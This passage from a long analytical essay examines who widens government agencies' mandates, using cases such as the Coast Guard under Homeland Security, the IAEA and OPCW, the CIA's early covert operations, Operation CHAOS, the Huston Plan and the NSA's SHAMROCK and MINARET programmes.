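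The Coast Guard is their best case. It guards ports, but it also polices overfishing, oil spills and ship safety, and before the attacks it spent 62% of its operating hours on non-security work. Members of both parties feared that this work would suffer. The House committee handling the bill voted to leave the Coast Guard out, and Ridge also advised against including it. The White House insisted on moving the whole agency, and on a reorganisation that cost nothing extra. Congress wrote protections for the older tasks into the law, but it also let the new secretary shift resources between them.

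According to Cuéllar, the Coast Guard's security hours had risen by 1,200% by 2005. Hours spent protecting fish and other marine life fell by a third, hours on marine safety by 43% and hours on environmental protection by 64%. Those three falls came before the Coast Guard's move to the Department of Homeland Security was complete, so the attacks and the port duties that followed must explain much of them. Later changes are more direct evidence of the department's effect. The share of Coast Guard resources spent on work other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, while its regular budget stayed nearly flat. The Coast Guard had been issuing about one major safety or environmental rule a year, but it issued none in its first four years in the department.

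The figures show the older work shrinking, but not that the White House intended this. Cuéllar points out that the administration split other agencies, leaving much of the customs revenue authority at the Treasury, so it could have left the Coast Guard's environmental work elsewhere. A more innocent explanation for keeping the Coast Guard whole is that the same crews and ships do all of its jobs and are hard to divide. A promise of no new spending also makes any bill easier to pass.

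On either explanation, the agencies did not start the expansion. No law took away the Coast Guard's old tasks, so its mandate grew on paper while its work on fish and oil spills shrank. Legislators also had their own authority to protect. The 9/11 Commission asked Congress to consolidate its oversight of the department, and Welder and Kwon report in *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* that this was the commission's only major recommendation still unimplemented twenty years later.

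### Making an issue a security issue

The emergency behind homeland security was obvious, but politicians can also widen a mandate by persuading people that a familiar problem is an emergency. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, often a minister or a general, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the state. Securitization succeeds only if the audience agrees, and measures that would normally be unacceptable then seem justified. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over them.

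The theory concerns how people argue, so a securitized threat may still be real. Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, accepted that criminals and hostile states endangered computer networks, but objected that supporters of new federal powers spoke of "cyber doom" without evidence that the public could check.

The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler thinks that cybersecurity has since become the frame for problems that have little to do with it, such as misinformation, children's use of social media, antitrust and sex trafficking. She calls this "cybersecuritization". According to the abstract of her article, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*, the framing makes security seem to outweigh every competing consideration, so policymakers stop weighing them. They also defer to technical specialists, and the public finds it harder to see who made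 the decision and why. Fidler expects the practice to spread.

Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, apply the argument to Congress's debate about who should control advanced AI, where competing bills would give authority to Homeland Security, the Commerce Department or private companies. They warn that "cybersecurity" can become "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices". The warning holds even if AI models are dangerous in the hands of hackers, because that danger is a reason to give some agency power over hacking capabilities but does not settle whether the same agency should deal with AI's effects on elections or children. An agency that already has the experts and clearances will look like the natural choice for both.

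Securitization does not by itself favour the view that politicians are responsible, because Niskanen's officials did much the same when they appealed to a military "requirement". To decide between the two views, a historian has to find out who made the argument first and who needed persuading.

### When a mandate ought to widen

The argument for widening mandates is that threats change and laws do not keep up. Callander and Krehbiel describe how a fixed policy can "drift", producing different results as circumstances change. A legislature that never updates a mandate is therefore choosing to let the agency protect people less well each year. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, observes that in 2001 the United States had few institutions that could cope with an attack on the scale of 9/11. The Federal Emergency Management Agency was small and had planned for terrorism by domestic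 political radicals.

The usual example of a failure to adapt is "the wall" between American intelligence officers and criminal investigators. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allowed wiretaps of suspected foreign agents under a different standard from the one for criminal warrants. Judges and government lawyers worried that prosecutors would use these wiretaps to avoid the criminal standard, so in 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for contacts between the FBI's intelligence investigators and criminal prosecutors. The wall restricted what the government could do with information it already had, so removing it would count as mission creep.

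The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) found that officials misunderstood these procedures almost at once. The rules covered sharing with prosecutors, but many FBI agents came to believe they could not share intelligence even with criminal investigators in their own bureau. In August 2001 the FBI began looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack one of the planes on September 11. An agent in New York investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, asked to join the search. An FBI analyst told him that the wall forbade it. He wrote back that someday someone would die and the public would not understand why.

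The Commission concluded that the analyst was wrong. Al-Mihdhar had possible links to the Cole bombing, so the agent could have searched for him under the existing criminal case. The National Security Agency had also already cleared its information for the agent to use. The Commission thought the FBI could have held al-Mihdhar on immigration grounds or as a witness, though it could not know whether a larger search would have found him in time.

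John Ashcroft, the attorney general, had told the Commission that the wall was the greatest structural cause of the attacks. He blamed a 1995 memo by Jamie Gorelick, a former Justice Department official who was by then one of the commissioners. Gorelick replied that the memo dealt with particular cases and that Ashcroft's deputy had reaffirmed the 1995 procedures in August 2001. Congress had already loosened the law with the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. A year later, a special appeals court ruled that the 1978 act had never required the wall.

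The episode is therefore weaker support for wider mandates than people often assume, because the law already allowed the search that mattered most and clearer instructions might have been enough. But it does show a drawback that supporters of narrow mandates should take seriously. Officials who expect punishment for exceeding their authority, and who are unsure of its limits, will do less than their mandate allows, and the shortfall may come to light only after a disaster.

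### Telling the two views apart

Funding is one clue to whether politicians or officials enlarged an agency's mandate. Officials who want their agency to grow are likely to seek tasks that come with funding and resist those that do not. If an agency is given unfunded work that its defenders opposed, as the Coast Guard was, politicians are the more likely cause. If officials drafted a request for new powers before a crisis, that would suggest they were the cause, even if Congress granted the powers during the crisis and took the credit.

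It is also easier to tell who had control when either the overseers or the agency's officials changed, but not both. If the overseers change, the officials stay, and the agency's work shifts to match the new overseers' views, the politicians probably had control. The FTC after 1977 comes close to such a case, although it also got a new chairman that year. If an agency keeps expanding under committees with opposite views, its own officials are a better explanation for the expansion.

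Cases in which an agency is refused new work are also informative, though historians of mission creep rarely collect them. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force did not include CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, although experts thought the task force might struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA's help. An agency with a strong claim to new work evidently cannot just take it. The omission would be stronger evidence if CISA were known to have asked to join.

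An expansion that officials hid from the people supervising them would be the clearest evidence that agencies enlarge their own mandates. The lack of a public record of approval does not prove that officials hid an expansion, because a president or a committee chairman may have approved it privately and preferred not to sign anything. For an intelligence agency, the documents that would settle the question can stay classified for decades.

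## The view that many narrow mandates stay narrow

The two explanations so far agree that somebody wants a wider mandate. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that the agency itself often does not. In *Bureaucracy* (1989) he argued that officials usually care more about autonomy than about size. Autonomy here means the freedom to run a core task without rivals or close supervision, and new work can easily reduce it. Wilson offered agency heads who want autonomy roughly this advice:

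- Look for tasks that no other agency performs.
- Fight any agency that tries to perform yours.
- Avoid tasks that differ much from the agency's central mission.
- Be wary of joint ventures.
- Avoid tasks that will divide or anger the groups the agency depends on.
- Avoid repeating the kind of failure that once brought the agency into disgrace.

Most of this advice is to turn work down. But the advice to look for tasks that nobody else performs gives an agency a reason to expand, and a new agency in a new field will find plenty of such tasks.

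Wilson's best-known example is the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, who ran it from 1924 to 1972 and kept it out of drug enforcement. Drug investigators work undercover among people with a lot of cash and good reasons to bribe them. A Kirkus review of *The Investigators*, Wilson's 1978 book on FBI and narcotics agents, mentions Hoover's wish to keep his men from temptation. According to a LessWrong post on *Bureaucracy* by davekasten, a policy consultant, another of Wilson's reasons was that the FBI was proud of its record on solved cases and had little to gain from taking on drug trafficking, which nobody could "solve" the way the FBI could solve a kidnapping.

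Other agencies were just as reluctant to expand. According to davekasten, the Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two thirds of its budget. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in exchange for less oversight by the Pentagon. Social Security Administration staff had enjoyed sending pension cheques to the elderly, and their morale collapsed when they also had to judge who was disabled enough for benefits. If officials sought to maximise their budgets, as Niskanen argued, they would have welcomed the food stamp and disability programmes.

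Wilson's examples show that officials often do not want a wider mandate, but their reluctance keeps the mandate narrow only if politicians do not widen it anyway. The Department of Agriculture still runs food stamps, and the Social Security Administration still decides disability claims. In 1982, ten years after Hoover's death, Ronald Reagan's attorney general gave the FBI shared authority over drug crime.

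Hoover's FBI was not a narrow agency either. With Franklin Roosevelt's encouragement, it began collecting intelligence on communists and fascists in 1936, and from 1956 to 1971 it ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations. Hoover avoided drug work, which would have brought rivals, bribes and poor results, but accepted secret political work, which brought few rivals and hardly any supervision. Wilson's theory fits both choices, so it is more useful for predicting which new tasks an agency will accept than for predicting that it will accept none.

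Narrowness can also be harmful, because an agency may refuse unfamiliar work that somebody needs to do. An essay in the online magazine Law & Liberty describes *Bureaucracy* as a book mainly about stasis, in which outside constraints and internal culture leave agencies unable to perform critical tasks.

### Reputation

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines how some American agencies won autonomy between 1862 and 1928. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon 2009) summarises his definition of an autonomous agency as one that can keep acting on its own wishes without a politician, court or organised interest stopping it. Such an agency needs preferences of its own, the capacity to act on them, and legitimacy, which comes from a reputation, among supporters who disagree about much else, for doing something that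 no other body does as well.

A good reputation gives officials a reason to be selective, because they can damage it by taking on work they do badly. Caughey and colleagues cite a study of the Federal Emergency Management Agency as evidence that reputations are fragile. But the agencies Carpenter admired most, the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, used their reputations to grow. The Post Office won a savings bank and a parcel service from Congress, and Agriculture's chemists won the power to police food and drugs. Politicians also like to give new work to agencies that have done well, and Caughey and colleagues point out that an existing agency can influence the terms on which it receives a task. So a good reputation helps an agency both to refuse work it does not want and to get work it does. Carpenter thought few agencies ever reach this position.

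### Survival is a poor measure of scope

Research on how often agencies disappear can look like evidence on mission creep. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 organisations that were in the US executive branch in 1923, about 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), finding that 62% of some 400 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had gone by the end of the period. Agencies were in most danger, he found, when their political opponents came to power.

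Much of the difference between Kaufman's and Lewis's findings comes from method. Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973, including many from the New Deal and the Second World War. His list also began with organisations that had already survived until 1923, whereas Lewis tracked agencies from their creation.

Neither study measured what the surviving agencies did. The American Battle Monuments Commission has done much the same work since 1923, looking after war memorials and cemeteries abroad. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics was founded in 1930. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson merged it with an office that policed stimulants and hallucinogens, and in 1973 Richard Nixon folded the merged bureau into the new Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A count of closures would include both bureaus, even though the DEA had a wider mandate than either.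 Agencies can therefore close at a high rate despite a lot of mission creep, or survive for a long time with very little.

### International bodies with one task

Political scientists have measured scope more directly for international organisations. *Patterns of International Organization*, by Lenz, Bezuijen, Hooghe and Marks, covers 72 of them between 1950 and 2010 and distinguishes two types. A task-specific organisation deals with one defined problem, such as whaling or shipping on the Rhine, for whichever states the problem affects. A general-purpose organisation, such as the European Union or the Andean Community, serves a group of related countries and has open-ended goals.

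Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, extended the sample to 76 organisations, 44 task-specific and 32 general-purpose. They classified each one by looking for open-ended language in its founding documents. They used eight legal, financial and organisational indicators to count how many of 25 policy areas each organisation was responsible for in each year.

Hooghe and colleagues report that general-purpose organisations added an average of 6.2 policy areas between their founding and 2010, while task-specific organisations added about one. The yearly averages were 0.185 and 0.022. At those rates, a general-purpose body takes on a new area about every five years and a task-specific body about every 45. This is the best statistical evidence that narrow mandates usually stay narrow, and the sample is not limited to famous cases of creep.

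Hooghe and colleagues explain the gap by how much member states trust each other. States will sign an open-ended agreement only with countries whose intentions they think they understand, so general-purpose organisations tend to be small, with a median of ten members. Countries with little in common can still cooperate if they specify exactly what they will cooperate on. The median task-specific organisation has 110 members, and any of them may object to a new task. Hooghe and colleagues expect such a body to broaden its work only if its problem spreads into new areas.

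Whether a mandate stays narrow may depend more on the wording of the founding document than on the first list of tasks. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, from which the EU grew, had authority over only two industries, but the preamble to its treaty described it as the basis for a broader and deeper community of peoples.

Narrow wording may not be what keeps an organisation narrow. Hooghe and colleagues acknowledge that it makes little sense to treat the contract as the cause of the policy portfolio, because governments choose both together with the future in mind. States that distrust each other write narrow agreements and would probably have resisted expansion whatever the text said.

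The regressions have a similar limit. The book reports that a model based on founding contracts and shared norms explains more than half of the variation in policy scope over time. In the online appendix, Hooghe and colleagues multiply both measures by the organisation's age, and so assume that their effects build up year by year. The model can show that open-ended organisations widened their scope steadily as they aged, but it reveals less about what set off any particular expansion. Among the other factors in the appendix, which included domination by one powerful state, only the members' level of democracy predicted growth with any regularity.

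The measure also misses expansion within an existing policy area. An organisation's score stays the same if it gains the power to enter private buildings or starts sharing its files with the police. The sample leaves out some important narrow bodies, including the chemical weapons inspectorate and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

### What happened in the pandemic

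If crises widen mandates, as Higgs argued, COVID-19 should have widened many of them. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID-19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, examined the websites of 75 organisations to see how each responded between March and June 2020. Twenty-two did nothing or only issued statements, 35 kept to their existing tasks or tools, and 18 took on new tasks or created new policy instruments. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for example, started providing humanitarian aid.

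Fewer than 18 organisations moved into new subjects, because an organisation could qualify for the top group just by creating a new instrument. Debre and Dijkstra placed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) there for creating a short-term credit line, although they judged that it had stayed within its existing scope.

General-purpose organisations responded more ambitiously than task-specific ones, and the coefficients imply that their odds of a stronger response were roughly seven to nine times as high. Organisations with ten times as many secretariat staff had about 1.6 times the odds. Those that worked on health, trade or borders were no more likely to expand than the rest, which is surprising if mandates widen because a problem requires it. Large secretariats have people to spare and can draft proposals quickly, so keeping an agency's staff small might help keep its mandate narrow.

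The study covers four months and relies on what organisations published about themselves. Debre and Dijkstra argue that the first months of a crisis set the later course, but some governments may have widened mandates only after they had time to negotiate.

### What the staff work on

The work done under a treaty can change while the treaty stays the same. Liu (2026) measures this in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, using 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu labelled 3,106 postings by hand, trained a language model to sort the rest into 27 categories, and calculated each category's share of each organisation's advertised work. By this measure, the work of the World Health Organization and UNESCO changed considerably while their formal scope stayed almost the same.

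Liu then asks when organisations move into a new field, comparing them before and after a sudden change and using organisations whose work is remote from that field to control for general trends. Liu treats an organisation's largest member economy as its lead state, and judges that state's priorities mainly from its speeches at the UN General Assembly. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, organisations whose lead state had become more interested in AI raised the share of their work on AI and telecommunications by about 24 percentage points. The share did not change significantly in organisations whose lead state was uninterested. Climate work followed the same pattern around the Paris negotiations of 2015.

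Organisations have also pulled back from work they had taken on, which would not happen if expansion were irreversible. In the year after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, US-led development organisations cut the climate share of their advertised work by about 26 percentage points relative to those led by other states. Across all US-led organisations, the fall was about 9 points and not statistically significant.

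Liu thinks senior officials usually initiate the expansion, guessing what the lead state will value. Fourteen interviews with staff support this, as does a test using 342,812 donations that governments had reserved for particular purposes. Organisations that received more money for climate work did not later do more of it, so donors' money does not seem to have caused the expansion. Officials can guess wrong. The Biden administration cared about climate change, but in 2023 a senior Treasury official still said the IMF should not be an expert on it.

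The AI estimate needs caution because AI made up well under 1% of the advertised work across all organisations, even at its peak, so most of the 24-point increase probably came from telecommunications. Liu also counted the United States as uninterested, although its speech mentioned AI, because it preferred to leave AI governance to companies and national agencies. That judgement is reasonable, but a different one could change the groups. The broader finding that operational scope changes much more than formal scope does not depend on the AI estimate.

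These results give mixed support to the view that narrow mandates stay narrow. Officials did not expand into every fashionable subject, and they gave up some of the new work. But a treaty that lists a single task does little to prevent expansion if the most powerful member wants the staff to take on other work.

### The nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for many proposals for an international AI body, is a useful test because governments founded it to deal with a technical and dangerous subject. Liu finds that only about 60% of its advertised work concerns energy, and counts the rest, in fields such as health, environment and agriculture, as outside the core mandate. However, the IAEA's 1956 statute already made it an objective to promote the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity". Using nuclear techniques to develop better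 seeds for farmers is therefore not mission creep when measured against the founding text.

The agency's inspections changed more. Until the early 1990s its inspectors mostly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors visited regularly, and the world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1993 the agency's staff, under director Hans Blix, began working out how to detect undeclared activity. They separated the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples at sites already under inspection, from those that needed new legal authority.

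In May 1997 the IAEA's board, which consists of member states, approved the Additional Protocol, a model text for the new authority. Under it, a country reports on its uranium mines, its nuclear fuel cycle research and its production of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. It must also admit inspectors to many more places, sometimes at two hours' notice. Officials drafted much of the proposal, but governments alarmed by Iraq and North Korea wanted it too, and countries with large nuclear industries bargained over how intrusive it would be. It is hard to say that either the officials or the governments initiated it alone.

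Each country decides whether to accept the protocol. More than 140 have brought it into force, while Brazil and Argentina have not. The IAEA still cannot punish a country that cheats, and can only report it to the UN Security Council. It has no general right to inspect the arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers. The agency also kept to nuclear work when it could easily have expanded. In 1991 the Security Council wanted inspectors to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles as well as its nuclear programme, but it gave the IAEA only the nuclear work and created a separate commission for the rest.

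The IAEA's work widened somewhat after September 2001. Member states asked Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, to review what the agency was doing against nuclear terrorism, and in March 2002 the board approved a plan funded mainly by voluntary contributions. The agency had already issued advice on guarding nuclear material and kept records of smuggling. The new programme was much larger and gave more attention to radioactive sources in hospitals and factories. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion but could be used in a "dirty bomb". Governments remained responsible for security at their own sites, which the agency's experts visit only by invitation.

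### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also gained a new power while still dealing only with chemical weapons, though in a much more hostile atmosphere. Since 1997 it has checked that countries destroy their chemical weapons and inspected chemical plants. It can also investigate reported attacks, but its fact-finding mission in Syria, which began in 2014, established only whether chemical weapons had been used. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW team to identify who was responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017.

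Britain called a special session of the OPCW's members after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018 and the attack on the Syrian town of Douma that April. In June the members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision also let the director-general help any member that wanted to find out who was behind an attack on its own territory.

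Russia objected that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not give the OPCW this power and that the decision intruded on the Security Council's role. Russia could have blocked an amendment to the convention, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. An ordinary decision on a matter of substance needs only two thirds of the votes cast, so supporters needed to argue that the convention already allowed the work. Governments, rather than officials, thus widened the mandate by reinterpreting it.

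The new investigators reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. They pass their findings to the OPCW's executive council and the UN, and governments decide what to do. The investigators are not a court and cannot punish anyone.

The members widened the scope of inspections again in November 2019, when they added the family of nerve agents used in Salisbury to the list of chemicals that countries must declare. Russia agreed to the change. The convention had always banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the addition changed only what countries must report and what inspectors can check.

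## Who widened the mandates of the CIA and the NSA

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence and runs secret operations abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. Both work mostly under secret orders, whereas the nuclear and chemical inspectorates work under published treaties and their members usually decide in the open. Investigators in the 1970s and leakers since then have made many of the agencies' secret orders public, so most of the well-known expansions can now be traced to whoever first asked for them.

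### How the CIA came to run covert operations

The first expansion came from inside the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, much as Downs would have expected. President Truman created the group in January 1946 to coordinate the intelligence work of the State, War and Navy departments, which lent it staff and money but kept their own intelligence services. Its second director, General Hoyt Vandenberg, wanted more independence. Within a year he had won control of a budget, a network of spies and the right to do original research, according to the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. A collection of documents from the CIA (1994) also attributes the expansion partly to Vandenberg's manoeuvring. State Department historians record that when Clark Clifford, a White House lawyer, worried that a draft bill for a permanent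 agency might give it control over the FBI, Vandenberg's lawyer, Lawrence Houston, helped persuade him that the original concept should change.

The National Security Act of 1947 turned the group into the CIA. The agency was to coordinate and evaluate intelligence. When the new National Security Council (NSC), a committee under the president, directed it to, it was also to perform "other functions and duties related to intelligence" that affected national security. The act gave it "no police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal-security functions". The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* points out that the act contained no specific authority for covert operations, which a government conceals so that it can plausibly deny responsibility.

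James Forrestal, who became the first secretary of defense that September, asked whether the act nevertheless allowed sabotage, secret propaganda and support for resistance movements. The CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, thought it did not. Houston, by then the agency's general counsel, agreed. As Corke recounts in *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare*, Houston called such work "an unwarranted extension" of the mandate. He thought Congress would have to authorise and fund it.

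The Truman administration widened the CIA's mandate without waiting for Congress. In November 1947 the heads of the armed services proposed that the State Department run covert propaganda, and Truman approved. George Marshall, the secretary of state, objected that exposure would discredit American foreign policy. Within three weeks the National Security Council reversed the decision and gave the work to the CIA in a secret directive, NSC 4-A. The CIA had funds it could spend without explaining them to Congress, and a third of its staff had served in the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime agency that ran spies and saboteurs. It was also a convenient choice for more powerful departments, which wanted the operations carried out but didn't want to be blamed for them.

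In June 1948 a second directive, NSC 10/2, extended the mandate from propaganda to economic warfare, sabotage and help for guerrillas. Historians have usually explained this by the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the war scare that followed. Corke thinks these events mattered little and that the main cause was George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, who distrusted Hillenkoetter and wanted to take covert operations away from him. The documents show that Kennan's staff did propose the expansion and wanted a separate organisation under State Department direction. But fear of the Soviet Union, rather than Kennan's rivalry with Hillenkoetter, explains why the rest of the NSC agreed to such aggressive operations.

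By then the CIA was defending its territory. In a June 1948 memorandum, Hillenkoetter's deputy, Wright, recorded the director's alarm at attempts to destroy the agency's existing covert work. But five days later Hillenkoetter suggested letting the State Department run political warfare with no CIA connection. He seems to have wanted the work only if he could control it, which fits Wilson's view of what agency heads want.

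### Growth that nobody planned

Kennan expected a small force that might sit idle for years. The new covert office, the Office of Policy Coordination, had 302 staff in 1949. By 1952 it had 2,812, plus 3,142 contract workers overseas, and its foreign stations had increased from seven to 47.

The Korean War accounts for some of this growth, since the armed services wanted guerrilla operations in Asia. The Church Committee also blames the way the office organised its work. The office budgeted by estimating how many projects it would run, so it needed a steady supply to justify the next year's money. It judged its officers by the number and importance of the projects they started and managed. Divisions in Washington competed with each other and with the overseas stations to generate more projects. Niskanen's officials behave in much the same way, but with inspections instead of projects. Representatives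 of the State and Defense departments met the head of the office, Frank Wisner, about once a week, but he did not need their approval for individual projects.

In 1951 Hillenkoetter's successor, Walter Bedell Smith, worried that covert action was taking over the CIA and asked the NSC to rule on its proper scale. The NSC responded with another directive, NSC 10/5, which called for more covert action and gave the agency wider authority over guerrilla warfare.

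In *Limit CIA Role To Intelligence* (1963), Truman complained that the agency had strayed from its original job and become an operational arm of government that sometimes made policy. He denied responsibility for "cloak and dagger operations", although they had expanded steadily during his presidency, according to a history of the NSC on the Federation of American Scientists' website. His complaint is fairer as a criticism of how operations were supervised than of their expansion. When he left office, only the CIA's director and the president could order or stop an operation, according to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*.

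Eisenhower began to narrow that freedom in 1954, and a committee of senior officials gradually took on the job of approving major operations. The committee approved 163 covert actions under Kennedy and 142 under Johnson up to February 1967. But the CIA ran several thousand projects from 1961 onwards, and the committee and its successors considered only about 14% of them individually. The rest were supposed to be low-cost and low-risk. The historian Arthur Schlesinger complained in *CIA Reorganization*, a 1961 memorandum to Kennedy, that the agency tended to present its proposals to the State Department almost as accomplished facts.

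Congress never voted on whether the CIA should conduct covert action, but it repeatedly funded it. *Constitutional and Legal Basis for So-Called Covert Activities* (1962), a legal memorandum, mentions those appropriations alongside the NSC's directive. Few members of Congress knew what they were funding. In 1974, after reports of CIA operations in Chile, Congress required the president to approve each covert action personally and report it to congressional committees. Congress defined covert action in law in 1991, 44 years after the CIA's lawyer said the agency needed Congress's permission to conduct it.

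### Operation CHAOS

Truman's directives stretched a vague clause, but the ban on internal-security functions was clear. In the summer of 1967 Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the riots in American cities and the protests against the Vietnam War. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, set up a special group that August to find out, and the agency later named its work Operation CHAOS.

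The group's first study, in November 1967, found little evidence of foreign involvement. Studies in 1968, 1969, 1970 and 1971 reached much the same conclusion. *Special Operations Group*, part of the report by the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed in 1975, describes how the White House did not accept the answer each time and asked what gaps in the CIA's coverage might explain it. In June 1969 Tom Charles Huston, an aide to Richard Nixon, gave the agency ten days to list its resources and say how it could obtain "maximum possible coverage". The CIA then added staff and agents to prove that it had looked hard enough. Someone who is sure there is something to find can always consider an unsuccessful search inadequate, so such demands can continue indefinitely.

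By the time the operation closed, it had 52 staff and had compiled about 13,000 files, 7,200 of them on American citizens. Its computer index held the names of more than 300,000 people and organisations. The operation had sent over 3,000 memoranda to the FBI and 37 to the White House and other senior officials.

Helms knew that he was close to or past the agency's legal limits. In March 1968 he rejected a plan to put agents inside American protest groups because it seemed to exceed the agency's jurisdiction. In February 1969 he sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a paper with a section on American students and admitted that the subject was "not within the charter of this Agency". Many of his officers disliked the operation, and one division wanted nothing to do with it. In September 1969 Helms had to order the agency's directorates to cooperate.

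The White House started the widening, but the CHAOS staff took it further than any president had asked. They worked in a vaulted basement, and hardly anyone else in the CIA reviewed their work. They indexed every name in the reports they received. They opened a file on the publisher Grove Press because it had published a book by Kim Philby, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. They then added reviews of a sex film the company had released. Three of their agents reported on protest groups inside the United States, which breached the limits Helms had set. Helms testified that he did not know.

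The CIA had also broken the ban without prompting from the White House. From the early 1950s until 1973, its officers in New York opened letters between Americans and the Soviet Union, and investigators found no document in which a president authorised this. The CHAOS group later gave these officers a list of Americans to watch.

### Hoover and the Huston Plan

J. Edgar Hoover's response to Nixon in 1970 shows that security agencies do not always want more power. That June, Nixon told the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that he wanted better intelligence on radicals at home. White House aide Tom Charles Huston steered the resulting report, which set out options for burglary, mail opening, more wiretaps, more informants on university campuses and NSA monitoring of Americans' international calls. Hoover chaired the committee that wrote it, but he added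 footnotes objecting to most of the options.

Nixon approved most of the plan in July. Hoover took his objections to John Mitchell, the attorney general, whom nobody had consulted, and Mitchell persuaded Nixon to withdraw his approval within days.

Hoover opposed the Huston Plan to protect the FBI, not civil liberties. The FBI had burgled offices and opened mail for decades before he ended most of it in the mid-1960s, and COINTELPRO was still running. But he was 75, the courts and the press had become less forgiving, and he did not want the FBI to take the blame for burglaries that Nixon had approved only privately. The plan would also have set up a permanent committee of several agencies to oversee domestic intelligence, which he had always treated as the FBI's territory. His resistance is good evidence against the idea that agencies take every power they can get, and it fits Wilson's theory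 that they care most about autonomy. It gives little reason to think that respect for the law restrained him.

Other officials wanted the plan, including Hoover's deputy for intelligence, William Sullivan, who helped Huston to shape it, and the NSA's director, Admiral Noel Gayler, who favoured looser rules. The FBI's director and his deputy wanted opposite things, so it can be misleading to ask what "the agency" wanted.

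The report also misled President Nixon. It stated that the government had stopped opening mail secretly, although the CIA was still doing it in New York. The NSA was already monitoring the international messages of some Americans the plan would have allowed it to target, and it continued after Nixon withdrew his approval. Officials had therefore hidden at least two expansions from their superiors.

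### The NSA's borrowed targets

Truman created the NSA in October 1952 with a Top Secret memorandum that put the interception of foreign communications under one organisation. Congress passed no law defining its work. When Church opened public hearings on the agency in October 1975, he said that most Americans did not know its name (Church Committee, *Intelligence Activities*, 1975).

The NSA's orders limited it to foreign intelligence but did not precisely define that term. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reports that its meaning broadened and narrowed depending on what policymakers wanted to know. The NSA's general counsel told the committee that no statute controlled or limited the agency's foreign intelligence work, and that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply to intercepting Americans' international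 messages for foreign intelligence.

The largest programme, SHAMROCK, began before the NSA existed. In August 1945 the Army asked three telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' telegrams. The companies' lawyers warned that this would be illegal in peacetime, so the companies asked for the attorney general's protection. Forrestal told them in 1947 that Truman approved and that they would not face prosecution, at least under the current administration. Officials repeated the assurance in 1949, and there is no evidence that the companies ever asked again. The NSA inherited the arrangement, and in the programme's later years its analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month.

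The original targets were foreign, but the NSA had access to nearly all the international telegrams that two of the companies carried. It could therefore search them for anyone, and the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and others had been giving it lists of Americans since the early 1960s. In 1967 the Defense Department asked for help in finding foreign influence on antiwar and civil rights groups, and the lists grew. The NSA formalised the work in 1969 under the code name MINARET, extended it to people whose activities might lead to civil disturbances, and told its staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. It relied on the agencies that sent the names to decide whether their requests were legal. The board that set the NSA's priorities never discussed the civil-disturbance lists, although its members were submitting the names.

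The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs made a similar request in 1970. It wanted to listen to people arranging drug deals from public telephones in New York but had concluded that it could not legally tap the phones, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits that carried the calls. These circuits also carried calls from cities all over the country, which gave the NSA access to far more conversations than a wiretap would have captured. The bureau also supplied the names of 450 Americans and received about 1,900 reports.

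The CIA joined the monitoring in late 1972 but withdrew of its own accord in February 1973, after deciding that the work was law enforcement. The NSA came to the same view and stopped that June, though it kept listening to some of the same circuits for foreign intelligence until 1975.

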